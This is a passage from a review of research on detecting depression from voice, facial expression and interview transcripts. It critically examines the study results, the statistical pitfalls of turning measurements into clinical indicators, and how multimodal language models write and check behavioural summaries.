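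Yamamoto and colleagues' study is the closest match to a routine clinic. It used ten-minute unscripted interviews in Japan and a separate microphone for each speaker. After adjustment for age, sex and medication dose, Hamilton scores correlated with response delay at 0.46, with speech rate at −0.38 and with pause length at 0.30. Response delay, the strongest of the three, accounts for about a fifth of the variation in severity. Changes in patients' scores between visits correlated with changes in speech rate (*r* = −0.32). The correlations for changes in pause length and response delay were weaker (both 0.21) and would not remain significant after correction for three tests.

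These correlations are probably stronger than they would be in a clinic, for two reasons. The researchers analysed the visit at which each patient was most depressed. Interviewers also scored the Hamilton scale in the same sessions that supplied the recordings, so slow answers may have raised the ratings, just as a sad face can. This effect should be strongest for the Hamilton item on retardation, but response delay correlated less strongly with that item (0.31) than with the total score, perhaps because the item has only five steps.

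A self-report questionnaire avoids the problem because the score does not depend on how the patient sounds to a rater. Cummins, Dineley and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual markers of depression in remotely collected speech samples*, used the PHQ-8 with 585 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and the Netherlands who had a history of recurrent depression. Every two weeks for up to 18 months, an app prompted them to read part of a fable aloud and talk about something they were looking forward to. The final analysis included 461 people.

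In the reading task, slower speech went with higher PHQ-8 scores in all three countries. Speaking one standard deviation faster was associated with a score 0.20 points lower in the UK, 0.27 in Spain and 0.44 in the Netherlands. These differences are tiny on a 24-point scale where five points separate mild from moderate depression. The association is probably real, but it is too small for a clinician to infer a patient's score from her speaking rate.

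Pauses were a less reliable indicator of severity. Only the UK data linked the two with any confidence, and in the reading task higher scores unexpectedly went with fewer pauses. Cummins and colleagues concluded that depressed people mainly produce sounds more slowly, which they attribute to impaired movement rather than impaired thinking. A reading task favours that conclusion because the words are already on the screen. In free speech, higher scores did go with longer pauses in the UK, and speaking rate was no longer linked to severity in Spain.

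### What holds up and what does not

Reviews mostly agree on how depression affects the timing of speech. Uy and colleagues found that depressed people generally spoke more slowly in the 19 studies of speech rate, and paused longer or more often in the 27 studies of pausing. Only four studies measured response delay, although Yamamoto and colleagues got their strongest result from it. *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment* (2026), a systematic review and meta-analysis, also reports longer pauses in most studies, and shorter speaking time in more severe depression.

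Speaking time is less dependable than that suggests. Menne and colleagues asked 64 depressed patients and 71 healthy people at two German clinics to tell one positive and one negative story from their lives. The patients' negative stories averaged 81 seconds, compared with 31 for the healthy group, and contained 47 seconds of pauses, compared with 17. But pauses took up 58% of the patients' stories and 56% of the healthy group's, so most of the extra pausing came from telling longer stories. Menne and colleagues count total pause duration among the markers that held up across both clinics, but a clinician who saw it reported alone could easily mistake a talkative patient for a slowed one.

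Pitch is the most studied of the directly interpretable measurements, with 47 studies in Uy and colleagues' review, and depressed people generally had lower or less varied pitch. In Mundt's first study, pitch became more variable as patients improved, but Quatieri and Malyska reanalysed recordings from the same patients and found it more variable in the most depressed. They suggest that the results differed because they used conversation and Mundt used reading. Their correlations were also small, about 0.1 to 0.2. For jitter, they report a correlation of 0.11 with a *p* value of 0.03, which requires nearly 400 data points. They had only 35 patients, so they must have counted many recordings from each person as if they came from different people, which makes weak results look more certain than they are.

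In Cummins and colleagues' reading task, louder speech went with lower PHQ-8 scores in all three countries (0.28 to 0.43 points lower per standard deviation of loudness). They acknowledge that the way participants used their phones could have contributed (someone who feels low might, for example, leave the phone on the bed instead of holding it up), but they think this unlikely across so many recordings.

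The evidence on voice quality is contradictory. Quatieri and Malyska found more shimmer and a lower HNR in more severe depression. Cummins and colleagues found the reverse in British and Dutch readers, whose voices were steadier and clearer when they were more depressed. Menne and colleagues found both patterns for shimmer in one study. In the negative story, patients' shimmer averaged 14.7% in both Aachen and Oldenburg, while healthy people averaged 12.7% in Aachen and 16.9% in Oldenburg. Aachen used an Apple tablet and Oldenburg a Samsung one, and the healthy volunteers in Oldenburg averaged 16 years older. Menne and colleagues regard jitter and shimmer as products of the recording conditions. They describe spectral measurements as more robust, but in their own data the difference between patients and healthy people in the first MFCC also changed direction between the clinics.

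A model trained on many such measurements can fit the peculiarities of one clinic. Menne and colleagues' earlier model separated patients from healthy people in Aachen with an AUC of 0.93. When they trained a new model on the Aachen recordings and tested it in Oldenburg, the AUC was 0.63, slightly below the 0.67 they obtained from age, sex and years of education alone. Some of the researchers work for ki:elements, the company whose software computed the measurements, so they had little reason to understate its performance. Only 2 of the 68 studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed tested their results on an independent sample or dataset.

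### Other causes of the same changes

A slow, quiet or rough voice has many ordinary explanations.

| Cause | Likely effect on the voice | What would help a clinician recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| A cold or laryngitis | Lower, rougher voice with more jitter and shimmer | It clears up within a week or two |
| Sedating medication | Slower speech, longer response delay | It follows a new drug or a higher dose |
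| Drying medication | Sticky, less precise consonants and a rougher voice | The patient complains of a dry mouth |
| Smoking | Lower, rougher voice | It has been present for years |
| Older age | Slower speech, less steady voice | It is typical of people the same age |
| Parkinson's disease | Quiet, flat, slurred speech | Stiffness, tremor or small handwriting accompany it |
| Speaking a second language | Slower speech, more pauses | It disappears in the first language |

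The effects of medication on the voice are hard to separate from those of depression because the most severely ill patients tend to take the most drugs. In Yamamoto and colleagues' study, two thirds of the patients with major depression took drugs for anxiety or sleep and half took antipsychotics. They adjusted for dose but did not examine side effects such as sleepiness. Menne and colleagues compared patients on and off antidepressants within each clinic, partly because the drugs can cause a dry mouth, which can alter the voice, and found no significant differences. This is mildly reassuring, but only about a quarter of the 20 Oldenburg patients took antidepressants, and a group that small would reveal only a large effect. Neither clinic's sample included anyone taking benzodiazepines, a common class of sedative.

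Yamamoto and colleagues found that healthy participants spoke faster than patients with major depression, even though the healthy group was on average 14 years older and older people tend to speak more slowly. Age therefore hid part of the real difference in speech rate, but in other samples an age difference could just as easily create a false one.

Parkinson's disease may be the most difficult condition to account for, because it can cause depression as well as slow speech and a still face. Evidence is also lacking for people speaking a second language. The Oldenburg study excluded non-native speakers, and Cummins and colleagues' participants all recorded in the language of the country where they joined the study. A clinic that serves many immigrants therefore has little basis for interpreting those patients' speech rate or pauses.

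Comparing patients with their own earlier recordings removes the effect of an accent or decades of smoking, but not of a cold or a new sleeping pill. Voice measurements also vary from day to day and between devices. Noting the patient's current illnesses and medication changes at each recording would help the clinician rule them out as causes of a change in the voice.

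## Turning measurements into named indicators

These programs produce too much raw output for a clinician to read. In *Digital assessment of nonverbal behaviors forecasts first onset of depression*, the study of 359 girls, FaceReader analysed an average of 52,275 video frames per girl and scored 20 action units in each frame, or more than a million values per interview. The researchers reduced these to 21 by averaging the intensity of each action unit and the amount of head movement. Someone then has to decide whether a value is unusual, and that decision affects what the clinician reads at least as much as the measurement does.

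### From frames to a few numbers

Most published indicators use one of five kinds of aggregate.

| Aggregate | Example | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Smiles per minute | How long and how strong the smiles were |
| Mean | Average lip-corner intensity | Whether the face moved slightly all the time or strongly for a few moments |
| Variability | Standard deviation of pitch | When the changes happened |
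| Share of time | Percentage of frames with gaze on the interviewer | Whether it was one long look or many short ones |
| Longest run | Longest pause | The rest of the interview |

Suppose two patients each smile 12 times in a sixteen-minute interview, and every smile lasts four seconds and is equally strong. One patient spreads the smiles evenly, while the other smiles only in the first three minutes, when the interviewer is making small talk. Both smile 0.75 times a minute and for 5% of the time, and their lip-corner intensities have the same mean and standard deviation. The percentage, mean and standard deviation do not depend on the order of the frames. Only the longest stretch without a smile differs, at a little over a minute for the first patient and 13 minutes for the second. However, this measure tends to grow with the length of the interview, and a single misread frame can cut the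 stretch in two.

Averaging over questions loses information in the same way. Kayış and colleagues averaged each indicator over four answers, one of them about a good moment. A patient who smiled for eight seconds during that answer and not at all during the others would get the same average as one who smiled for two seconds in every answer. Only the first patient smiled more when recalling the good moment, which is the difference that matters for blunted reactivity.

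Researchers can keep some information about the order of frames by also summarising the changes from one frame to the next. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* does this with 18 statistics for each of 49 signals, or 882 numbers per recording. Most of these, such as the kurtosis of the frame-to-frame change in action unit 17, have no name that a clinician would recognise. *Two-stage Temporal Modelling Framework for Video-based Depression Recognition using Graph Representation* (2021) argues that simple averages lose the dynamics of the face, and instead encodes the whole course of a video as a graph. The graph keeps more information, but no part of it corresponds to a named behaviour.

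Two reasonable aggregates of the same frames can also change in opposite directions. Abbas, Sauder and colleagues (2021), in *Remote Digital Measurement of Facial and Vocal Markers of Major Depressive Disorder*, had patients describe pictures to their phones during their first four weeks on an antidepressant. For each emotion, the researchers computed an *intensity*, averaged over all frames, and a *count*, the share of frames in which that emotion was the most likely one. Happiness intensity rose during treatment, but happiness count did not change. When patients described neutral pictures, fear intensity rose while fear count fell.

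Both fear results can be true, because the intensity of every emotion rose, including anger and sadness. The patients' faces were moving more, so fear could become more intense and still be the most likely emotion in fewer frames. A clinician who saw only fear intensity would conclude that a recovering patient looked more afraid. The study had complete facial data for just 12 people and included only patients who had improved. It had no untreated group, so the changes could simply reflect people becoming more relaxed about talking to their phones.

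### Comparison with a reference group

The usual way to decide whether a value is notable is to convert it to a *standard score*, which expresses how many standard deviations it lies from the average of a reference group:

standard score = (patient's value − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

In a hypothetical example, a 70-year-old man smiles 0.9 times a minute. A reference group of adults of all ages and both sexes averages 2.1 smiles a minute with a standard deviation of 1.0, so his score is (0.9 − 2.1) ÷ 1.0 = −1.2. If smile rates follow a bell curve, about 12% of the group smile less often than he does. The clinician reads: "The patient smiled 0.9 times a minute, less often than almost nine in ten people in the reference group."

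Men of about his own age average 1.4 smiles a minute, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Compared with them instead, he scores (0.9 − 1.4) ÷ 0.8, or about −0.6, and roughly 27% of the group smile less often than he does. The same indicator from the same recording would now be reported as "The patient smiled 0.9 times a minute, within the usual range for men of his age."

In *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions*, McDuff, Kodra and colleagues (2017) analysed webcam recordings of 1,862 people watching advertisements at home. Women smiled in 26.0% of the recordings and men in 19.7%. The gap was widest in the United States, at almost nine percentage points, and was not significant in France or China. The difference in the strength of smiles is smaller. *Demographic effects on facial emotion expression* reports that women's average intensity of action unit 12 is about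 a sixth of a standard deviation above men's. Sex alone would therefore rarely move a patient's score as far as in the example. Sex matters much more for the voice, because using a single reference group for average pitch would make most men look low and most women high.

Closer matching is not always better, because narrow groups are small. If the matched group had only 20 men, its average could easily be wrong by 0.36 in either direction, so the patient's score could be anywhere from −0.2 to −1.1. Matching can also remove the difference the clinician is looking for. A depressed man would look ordinary compared with other patients at the same clinic, many of whom are depressed.

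Who counts as a healthy control depends on how "healthy" is defined. In *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?*, the German sample included 128 controls whom a structured diagnostic interview had classed as not depressed, but 31 of them scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Selecting controls by a PHQ-8 cutoff of 10 would have excluded those 31.

The percentages in the example also assume a bell curve, which many indicators do not follow. Of the 15 that Kayış and colleagues tested, only gaze towards the interviewer and word count followed one in both patients and controls. It is safer to count how many people in the reference group scored lower.

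### Comparison with the patient's own past

Suppose the same man smiled 1.9, 2.2 and 1.9 times a minute at his last three visits. His 0.9 today is within the usual range for his age but less than half his own average. For a clinician following his treatment, the drop from his own average is probably more useful. But a personal baseline treats the earlier recordings as normal, so if he was already depressed at those visits, an unchanged value means that he is still ill.

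Standard scores work badly here because a few visits give a poor estimate of how much a person normally varies. The three earlier rates have a standard deviation of 0.17, which would put today's standard score below −6. That score looks extreme mainly because the three earlier rates happened to be similar, and each rate also has measurement error. Showing all four rates would be less misleading.

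A baseline can also come from the same session. *Facial and Vocal Markers of Schizophrenia Measured Using Remote Smartphone Assessments* divides each action unit's intensity by its level at the start of the assessment, before the participant has seen anything. This adjusts for a person's resting face, but when the baseline is small, a change in it too faint to see on the face can greatly change the result. An average intensity of 0.6 becomes 6 if the baseline is 0.1 and 3 if it is 0.2.

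Länzlinger, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *IHearYou*, built a whole system on personal baselines, and it shows how far a chain of reasonable steps can travel from the signal. The software measures a person's voice at home in 25-millisecond frames and summarises it over ten-second windows. It converts each summary to a standard score against the speaker's own baseline and caps it at 3 in either direction, so that a burst of noise cannot dominate. It then reverses the sign where a low value is the expected effect of depression, as for speech rate, and combines the results into a score for each DSM-5 symptom. A smoothing step makes brief changes fade:

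smoothed score = (1 − β) × new score + β × previous smoothed score

With β set to 0.9 and one score a day, a single day at 3 after a run of zeros raises the smoothed score to only 0.3, but four days in a row at 3 raise it to just over 1. If the cut-off were 1, the symptom would count as present. The system reports support for a diagnosis of depression when enough symptoms are present to satisfy the DSM-5 rule.

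The arithmetic can be inspected, which is an advantage over a neural network, but the links from voice to symptom are much weaker. Jitter and shimmer count towards five symptoms, including depressed mood, loss of interest and change in weight or appetite. The researchers intend this overlap, so that other features can compensate when one is unreliable. But it also means that a hoarse throat raises five scores at once, the number the diagnostic rule requires. *Towards Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026), a later account of the same framework, covers only four symptoms, so the voice alone could never satisfy the rule.

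In 64 DAIC-WOZ interviews, Länzlinger and colleagues found that longer pauses, slower speech and flatter pitch were associated with slowing and poor concentration in the expected direction, but none of the associations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The recording supports pause length as an indicator, but reporting it as "diminished ability to think" adds an interpretation.

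### Comparison with a fixed cut-off

A fixed cut-off needs neither a reference group nor earlier recordings. Cut-offs of this kind are common inside the software, where they define a behaviour. Kayış and colleagues detected blinks from the *eye aspect ratio*, the height of the eye opening divided by its width, calculated from six points around the eye:

ratio = (distance p2–p6 + distance p3–p5) ÷ (2 × distance p1–p4)

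Points p1 and p4 are the corners of the eye, and the other four lie on the lids. The researchers counted a ratio below 0.20 as a closed eye. To measure how wide people held their eyes open, they averaged the ratio over only the frames where it was above 0.20.

These two rules together would misdescribe a tired patient whose lids droop to a ratio of 0.19. The software would record long blinks and leave the same frames out of the average for openness, so the patient's eyes would seem normally open between blinks. Kayış and colleagues found somewhat longer blinks in patients and no difference in openness. Either slowed blinking or heavy eyelids could explain this result.

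Cut-offs for a finished indicator, such as a response delay above which a clinician should take notice, are much rarer. The 3% reference limit for shimmer is an example.

### Two flags in forty

Suppose the software computes 40 indicators and flags any value among the most extreme 5% of the reference group. A person with nothing unusual about them would receive an average of 40 × 0.05 = 2 flags. If the indicators were independent, the chance of at least one flag would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Two flags such as "reduced smiling" and "long pauses" would look like evidence of depression to a clinician who already suspected it.

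Real indicators overlap; for example, longer pauses also lower the speech rate. The average stays at two flags per person, but the flags cluster, so more people get none and a few get five or six. Several flags can therefore look like separate signs that agree when they have a single cause, such as a badly placed microphone.

The standard correction (Bonferroni) divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 40 indicators, a value would have to lie more than three standard deviations from the mean to be flagged. The correction would therefore miss an important sign: in the illustrative reference groups, a patient who never smiled would score only −2.1 against the broad group and −1.75 against the matched one.

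A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings among the flags. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* used it to choose features for its models, with the limit set at 20%. When fewer than 20 features passed, the researchers kept the best 20. This rule is defensible for training a model that will be tested on other people, but in a clinical report it would give every patient at least 20 findings.

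It would be simpler to compute fewer indicators and choose them before the interview. A clinician interested in slowing may need only response delay, articulation rate and head speed. The summary should always state how many indicators were computed, for example "2 of 40 indicators fell outside the usual range, about as many as chance would produce."

### When a trained model supplies the list

Many systems train a model on labelled recordings to turn all of a patient's measurements into one depression score, instead of comparing single indicators. An *attribution method* then assigns each measurement a share of that score. The best known is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players.

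Suppose a model's average prediction is a 30% probability of depression. Given only a patient's smile rate, it would predict 45%; given only the gaze, 40%; given both, 50%. If smiling comes first, it adds 15 points and gaze adds 5. If gaze comes first, each adds 10. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so smiling receives 12.5 points and gaze 7.5. With more features it averages over every order:

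contribution of a feature = average over all orders of (prediction with the feature − prediction just before adding it)

The contributions always add up to the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a patient at 15% risk where the average is 10%, with age adding 2 percentage points, blood pressure adding 4 and current medication subtracting 1.

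A SHAP list reflects both the patient's behaviour and the model's weights, although it reads like a set of clinical observations, such as "reduced smiling, long response delay". Suppose a model adds up weighted standard scores. A patient's smiling is 0.6 standard deviations below average, and the model adds 10 points for each standard deviation, so smiling contributes 6 points. His response delay is extreme, at 2.5 standard deviations above average, but the model adds only 1 point for each standard deviation, so delay contributes 2.5. "Reduced smiling" heads the list, even though his smiling is ordinary and the clinician should hear about his delay. If the model gave response delay no weight, the list would omit it.

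The result also depends on the reference value from which the method measures each contribution, such as the value expected in an average healthy patient (*Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, 2026). The choice of reference group therefore matters here too, but the clinician cannot see it. SHAP can also misattribute importance among related inputs because it ignores the causal relations between them, according to *Causal SHAP* (2025). One long silence lowers the speech rate, raises the pause share and lengthens the average pause, and a clinician could mistake these three entries for three separate signs.

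If such lists described patients, different methods applied to the same recordings should produce similar lists. In *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, Estevez, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used each of several methods to select the 15 most important voice features in E-DAIC, then trained a neural network on each selection. With the features from LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, the network classified 82% of the test participants correctly. With SHAP's features it classified 67% correctly, the same as with 15 features chosen at random and slightly below the 69% it would have scored by calling everyone healthy. The 82% was the best of 15 combinations of model and feature set on the same test data, so it is probably too high. Even so, lists that led to such different results cannot all have captured how depressed people speak.

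*Multimodal AI for predicting comorbid REM sleep behavior disorder* describes a model that separated 12 patients with depression alone from 19 who also had a disorder in which sleepers act out their dreams. The paper presents the model's 20 highest-ranked features as "digital biomarkers" and describes altered muscle activity around the mouth as a signature of the combined condition. But the ranking would produce a top 20 even if the model had only learned the peculiarities of these 31 people, so a high rank alone doesn't establish that a feature is a biomarker.

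Attribution lists are more useful for checking the model. If background noise or the interviewer's prompts ranked high, developers could see that the model had learned a shortcut. The lists are also easier to interpret when the inputs have names. *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment* (2026) first has a model rate 14 voice features on five-step scales, then passes only those ratings to a classifier. Among the people it classified correctly, flat pitch and slow speech mattered most. A clinician can listen to the recording and dispute a rating of "slow". But the SHAP value shows only how much that rating changed the classifier's output, so a summary would also need to give the rating and how it compares with other people's.

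### Combining face, voice and words

A model that uses several channels can combine them at different stages. In *early fusion*, it receives the facial, vocal and verbal features together and can learn, for instance, that a smile means less when the voice is flat. In *late fusion*, a separate model scores each channel and a final step combines the scores. Hybrid designs use both. Some indicators combine signals by definition, such as Kayış and colleagues' "social smiling", which requires a smile and gaze towards the interviewer in the same frame.

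*Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (Weber, Weber and Lopez Alcaraz, 2025) describes a late-fusion model, tested on DAIC-WOZ, that takes a weighted average of three models' outputs and then calibrates the resulting probabilities. Alone, the models for raw audio, text and a table of computed speech and language features had AUCs of 0.42, 0.60 and 0.57. The combined model reached 0.88, which is surprising because the audio model did worse than chance. The reported detection rates are consistent with a test set of only 14 depressed people, 8 of whom the combined model detected. The researchers did not test it on another dataset.

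Adding channels does not always make estimates more accurate. Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing multimodal approaches for depression detection using large language models*, estimated PHQ-8 scores from E-DAIC. Their best result, an average error of 2.85 points, came from the transcript plus a measure of speech quality, and adding facial data did not improve it.

Late fusion keeps the separate scores available to the clinician. If the voice model gives a patient 80% and the face model 20%, an equal average is 50%, which looks as if the software found little. Seeing that the two scores differ, the clinician can return to the recording to find out why a lively face came with a slow, flat voice.

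## How multimodal language models write the summary

Separate scores for face, voice and words do not give the clinician a readable account of the patient. Many recent systems write this account with a *multimodal language model*, which takes sound, images or video as well as text and responds in text. Developers connect such a model to an interview in two main ways.

### Two routes from the recording to a sentence

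In the *indicator-to-text* design, measurement software computes the indicators, a program lists them as text, and the language model turns the list into prose. For the patient who was asked about her sleep, the list might give a response delay of 1.4 seconds and a pause share of 40%, higher than in 85% of the reference group. The model might write, "Pauses took up 40% of the patient's answer, a larger share than for 85% of the reference group," which anyone can check against the list. It might also write, "The patient seemed slowed and withdrawn." Withdrawal is not in the list, and slowing is an interpretation of the pauses.

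A developer can keep the summary from going beyond the measurements by inserting the numbers into fixed sentences instead of using a language model, though the prose is stiffer. Either way, the summary covers only what someone decided to measure, so it will not mention that the patient cried if no indicator detects crying.

In the *recording-to-text* design, the multimodal model receives the video and sound and describes the patient directly. It can mention tears, or a winter coat in July, even if no one has defined indicators for them. However, a sentence such as "the patient spoke slowly" is not based on a measured speech rate, so the clinician can check it only by playing the recording.

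### What reaches the model

Even in the recording-to-text design, software passes the model only a sample of the video frames, often one or two a second. Language models process their input as *tokens*, small units of text, image or sound, and accept only a limited number at once. If one image of the patient takes up 250 tokens, the 28,800 frames of a sixteen-minute interview would need 7.2 million, far more than most models accept. At one frame a second, the same interview would need 960 images and 240,000 tokens.

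Brief expressions can fall between the sampled frames. If the frames are evenly spaced, the chance of catching an expression at least once is:

chance = length of the expression in seconds × frames sampled per second (at most 1)

A smile that lasts 0.3 seconds has a 30% chance of appearing in video sampled at one frame a second and a 60% chance at two, while a four-second smile will always appear. Sampling therefore misses many brief smiles, which makes the patient look less expressive than she was. It also makes duration uncertain, because at one frame a second, a smile that appears in a single frame could have lasted a tenth of a second or almost two seconds.

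A model that receives still images can miss a movement entirely. The nod in the earlier example took 0.8 seconds, and the head was level at the start and again a second later. Images taken at those two moments would show no movement, although the tracking software measured an average speed of 18 degrees a second. Developers can reduce the problem by sending the model short clips, since a three-second clip at ten frames a second is only 30 images.

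Unlike the video frames, the audio has no gaps. Software usually converts it to a single channel with 16,000 samples a second, then to a picture of how much energy each frequency carries over time. An audio encoder, a neural network, turns that picture into embeddings. In Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each embedding covers about 40 milliseconds, so a response delay of 1.4 seconds spans about 35 of them. The model therefore receives a short sigh even if the video frames miss a short smile. But it has no component that counts embeddings to measure time, so any duration it writes is an estimate. Converting the audio to a single channel also mixes the two speakers' voices back together, unless the software has already removed the interviewer's.

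### EDA: tying each observation to a clip

EDA, the system Fu and colleagues tested on two collections of video blogs, combines the two designs. Conventional software measures the behaviour, and a multimodal model then checks each measurement against the clip it came from.

The system looks for nine cues that earlier studies linked to depression, five in the voice and four in the face and head. It divides a recording into three-second windows, applies a rule for each cue and merges neighbouring windows that show the same cue.

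| Cue | When the software marks it |
|---|---|
| Low loudness variation | Loudness stays within 8 decibels, and the range is among the narrowest quarter in that recording |
| Slow pitch change | Pitch changes at a rate among the slowest quarter in that recording |
| Slow articulation | Words per second of speech are among the slowest quarter in that recording |
| Long pause | Silence lasts at least half a second within one answer |
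| Repeated long pauses | Two or more long pauses occur within 15 seconds of one answer, with speech between them |
| Infrequent lip-corner lowering | Action unit 15 is present in at most 10% of frames |
| Frequent lip-corner tightening | Action unit 14 is present in at least 20% of frames |
| Downward head posture | The head is lower than the speaker's own average by more than one standard deviation for at least 1.5 seconds |
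| Limited head movement | Head angles vary by no more than about one degree for at least four seconds |

Several rules compare a speaker with themselves, so the names of the cues can mislead. Even a fast talker can be marked for slow articulation, because everyone's speech has a slowest quarter. The head rule, like the one Alghowinem and colleagues used, can miss someone who hangs their head throughout.

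For each mark, the software stores a record with the start and end times, the measurements, the source clip and notes on recording quality. In the patient's answer about sleep, the pauses of 1.5 and 2.2 seconds would each produce a record, but the 0.3-second gap would not. Together, the two pauses would also produce a record of repeated long pauses. If that record ran from the start of the first pause to the end of the second, it would cover 7.2 seconds, 51% of it silence. The software records missing video or failed face tracking separately, so that missing data is not mistaken for the absence of a cue.

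Qwen2.5-Omni then receives the clip, the definition of the cue and the measurements. It must judge whether the clip supports the cue and explain why in one line, citing one or two of the measurements. Under its instructions, it must not make up values or times. For a visual cue, it must use at least three neighbouring images that cover 80% of the interval. A longer version adds a model that looks for counter-evidence, with up to three seconds of context on each side, and another that decides between their answers. The longer version classified people no better, so Fu and colleagues adopted the shorter one.

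The check removed 22% of the marks in D-Vlog and 47% in LMVD. Some were presumably false, but others may have been correct marks that the model failed to confirm. For instance, lip-corner tightening that OpenFace detects across a whole window may be hard to see in three still images. The model also receives the measurements when it judges the clip, so its agreement with them is not fully independent.

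In the last step, the software compares the person's surviving records with those of people whose depression labels it has. For each measurement, it computes the distance to the depressed and non-depressed groups:

distance = (|person's value − group median| ÷ spread)², with the ratio in brackets capped at 4

The spread is normally the range covered by the middle half of the reference recordings. Suppose a person pauses for 40% of the time, the median is 36% for the depressed group and 28% for the others, and the spread is 8 percentage points. Measured in spreads, the squared distances from the two medians are 0.25 and 2.25, so on this measurement the person is closer to the depressed group. The system averages these squared distances over all the cues and picks the nearer group. A separate branch assesses the transcript, and if the two results disagree, the model reviews the text again.

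### What the EDA results measure

To test the system's marks, three researchers labelled the same three-second segments without seeing its output. When they disagreed about a cue, two counselling instructors joined them and all five voted. The human consensus matched 91.02% of the system's marks.

This figure does not count the cues that the system missed. If a recording contained 100 cues and the system marked 50, with 46 correct, it would score 92% while missing more than half. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring missed cues would require people to label recordings exhaustively. The figure also pools nine cues and two datasets, so one unreliable cue could go unnoticed. Because the people and the software worked with the same fixed windows, the test does not show how precisely the system detects when a behaviour starts and stops.

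In a separate classification test, Fu and colleagues compared EDA with asking the same model directly whether a person was depressed. EDA raised the F1 score from 86.89% to 94.50% on D-Vlog and from 72.58% to 82.46% on LMVD. The transcript branch alone reached 93.69% and 81.87%, so the behavioural records account for little of the gain. The D-Vlog result also comes from a favourable setting, in which the reference group included every other eligible recording in the same language. Fu and colleagues developed the system on these datasets, and they note that the same speaker could appear in both the reference group and the test.

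The records are more useful for showing that a correct observation may be weak evidence of depression. Downward head posture, for example, is the cue that differed between the groups in D-Vlog but not in LMVD, and even in D-Vlog it is only 1.13 times as common in the depressed group. Seeing it would raise a 50% probability of depression to 53% based on D-Vlog, and would not change it based on LMVD. A summary could truthfully report that the patient lowered her head for several seconds, and link to the clip, while giving the clinician little or no information about depression.

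### Rating the mental status examination from video

Researchers at UTHealth Houston and Yale University also used a model to generate text from recordings in a 2026 study in *npj Mental Health Research*. According to Geekweek Interia's *AI coraz lepiej radzi sobie z psychiatrią. Wyniki na poziomie lekarzy*, a Polish news report, they combined Qwen3-Omni, a newer model in the same family, with their own software. The system analyses a patient's words, tone of voice and behaviour on video, can combine observations from successive visits, and writes a justification for its ratings.

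The researchers tested the system on videos of *standardised patients*, people who act out prepared clinical cases. The system and teams of psychiatrists rated the same ten parts of the mental status examination: mood, appearance, behaviour and cooperation, speech, perception, suicidal thoughts, delusions, obsessions and compulsions, and the coherence and the pace of thought. Geekweek Interia reports that the system's overall assessment came close to the psychiatrists', but that it made mistakes in individual categories, including appearance and subtle movements.

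Those mistakes matter more for depression than the overall result suggests. Psychiatrists can rate suicidal thoughts, delusions, obsessions and, to a large extent, perception from what the patient says. A system can do well on these and still misjudge what it should have seen in the video. The cases in the news report were schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and bipolar disorder, so depression was not the main case, although bipolar disorder includes depressive episodes. Acting adds another difficulty, because actors slow their movements deliberately and may make the slowing easier to notice than a patient would.

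*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a tougher simulation that tested language models in general, had less favourable results. The models interviewed, examined, diagnosed and planned treatment for simulated patients built from 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records. The best model was 37.28 percentage points behind clinicians in objective psychiatric competence, and assessing mental status was one of the main bottlenecks.

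### What systems do without a picture

Most language-model systems for psychiatric interviews use only a transcript. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) measured what these systems miss as a result. At the Central Institute of Mental Health in Mannheim, they recorded three interviews of 24 to 33 minutes in which one trained performer portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia without a script. Ten language models received the transcripts, while 108 clinicians, mostly trainee psychiatrists, watched the videos. Both groups rated the 100 signs and symptoms of the AMDP system, a standard list in German-speaking psychiatry, as absent, present or not assessable. Three senior psychiatrists set the reference ratings by consensus.

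The best two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched the reference on 72% of items, while the clinicians averaged 68%. For the depression interview, GPT-5.1 scored 81% and the clinicians 79%. The models' scores come from the best of many combinations of model and settings, so Lenz and colleagues treat them as upper limits. The percentages refer to individual signs and symptoms, not diagnoses, according to the Central Institute of Mental Health's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI’s Potential in Psychopathological Assessment*.

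The average clinician is also an easy standard to beat. Lenz and colleagues found that the clinicians' most common rating was wrong on 69 of the 300 items, compared with 84 for GPT-5.1. The model was more useful for resolving disagreements between clinicians, who differed on 35.5% of ratings when paired in a simulation. When they disagreed about the depression interview, the model's rating was correct 69% of the time, compared with 63% for a board-certified psychiatrist's rating and 42% for a random choice between the two clinicians' ratings.

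Nine of the 100 items, including blunted affect, motor restlessness and mannerisms, depend on observation. GPT-5.1 answered "not assessable" for 17 of the 27 ratings of these items across the three interviews (63%). The most common clinician rating for these items was never "not assessable". That is the appropriate answer from a transcript, but the scoring counted it as an error whenever the experts had given a rating. The other ten ratings are more worrying, because the model rated behaviour it could not see. On the schizophrenia interview, it got none of the nine items right.

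Clinicians tended to make the opposite mistake. Of the 69 errors in their most common ratings, 44 were items that they rated as present or absent although the experts considered them impossible to assess. Clinicians as well as software therefore make unsupported statements, and a model that declines to rate an item could sometimes correct a clinician.

*ADAPTS* excludes psychomotor retardation and agitation from the 17-item Hamilton scale, and an item on the patient's behaviour from an anxiety scale, to stop the model from inferring behaviour that the transcript cannot establish. Fifteen language-model agents score the remaining Hamilton items. Each agent searches the transcript for evidence of one symptom and writes a justification before giving a score. Across 204 interviews and five language models, total scores on these items correlated with the human ratings at 0.80 to 0.85.

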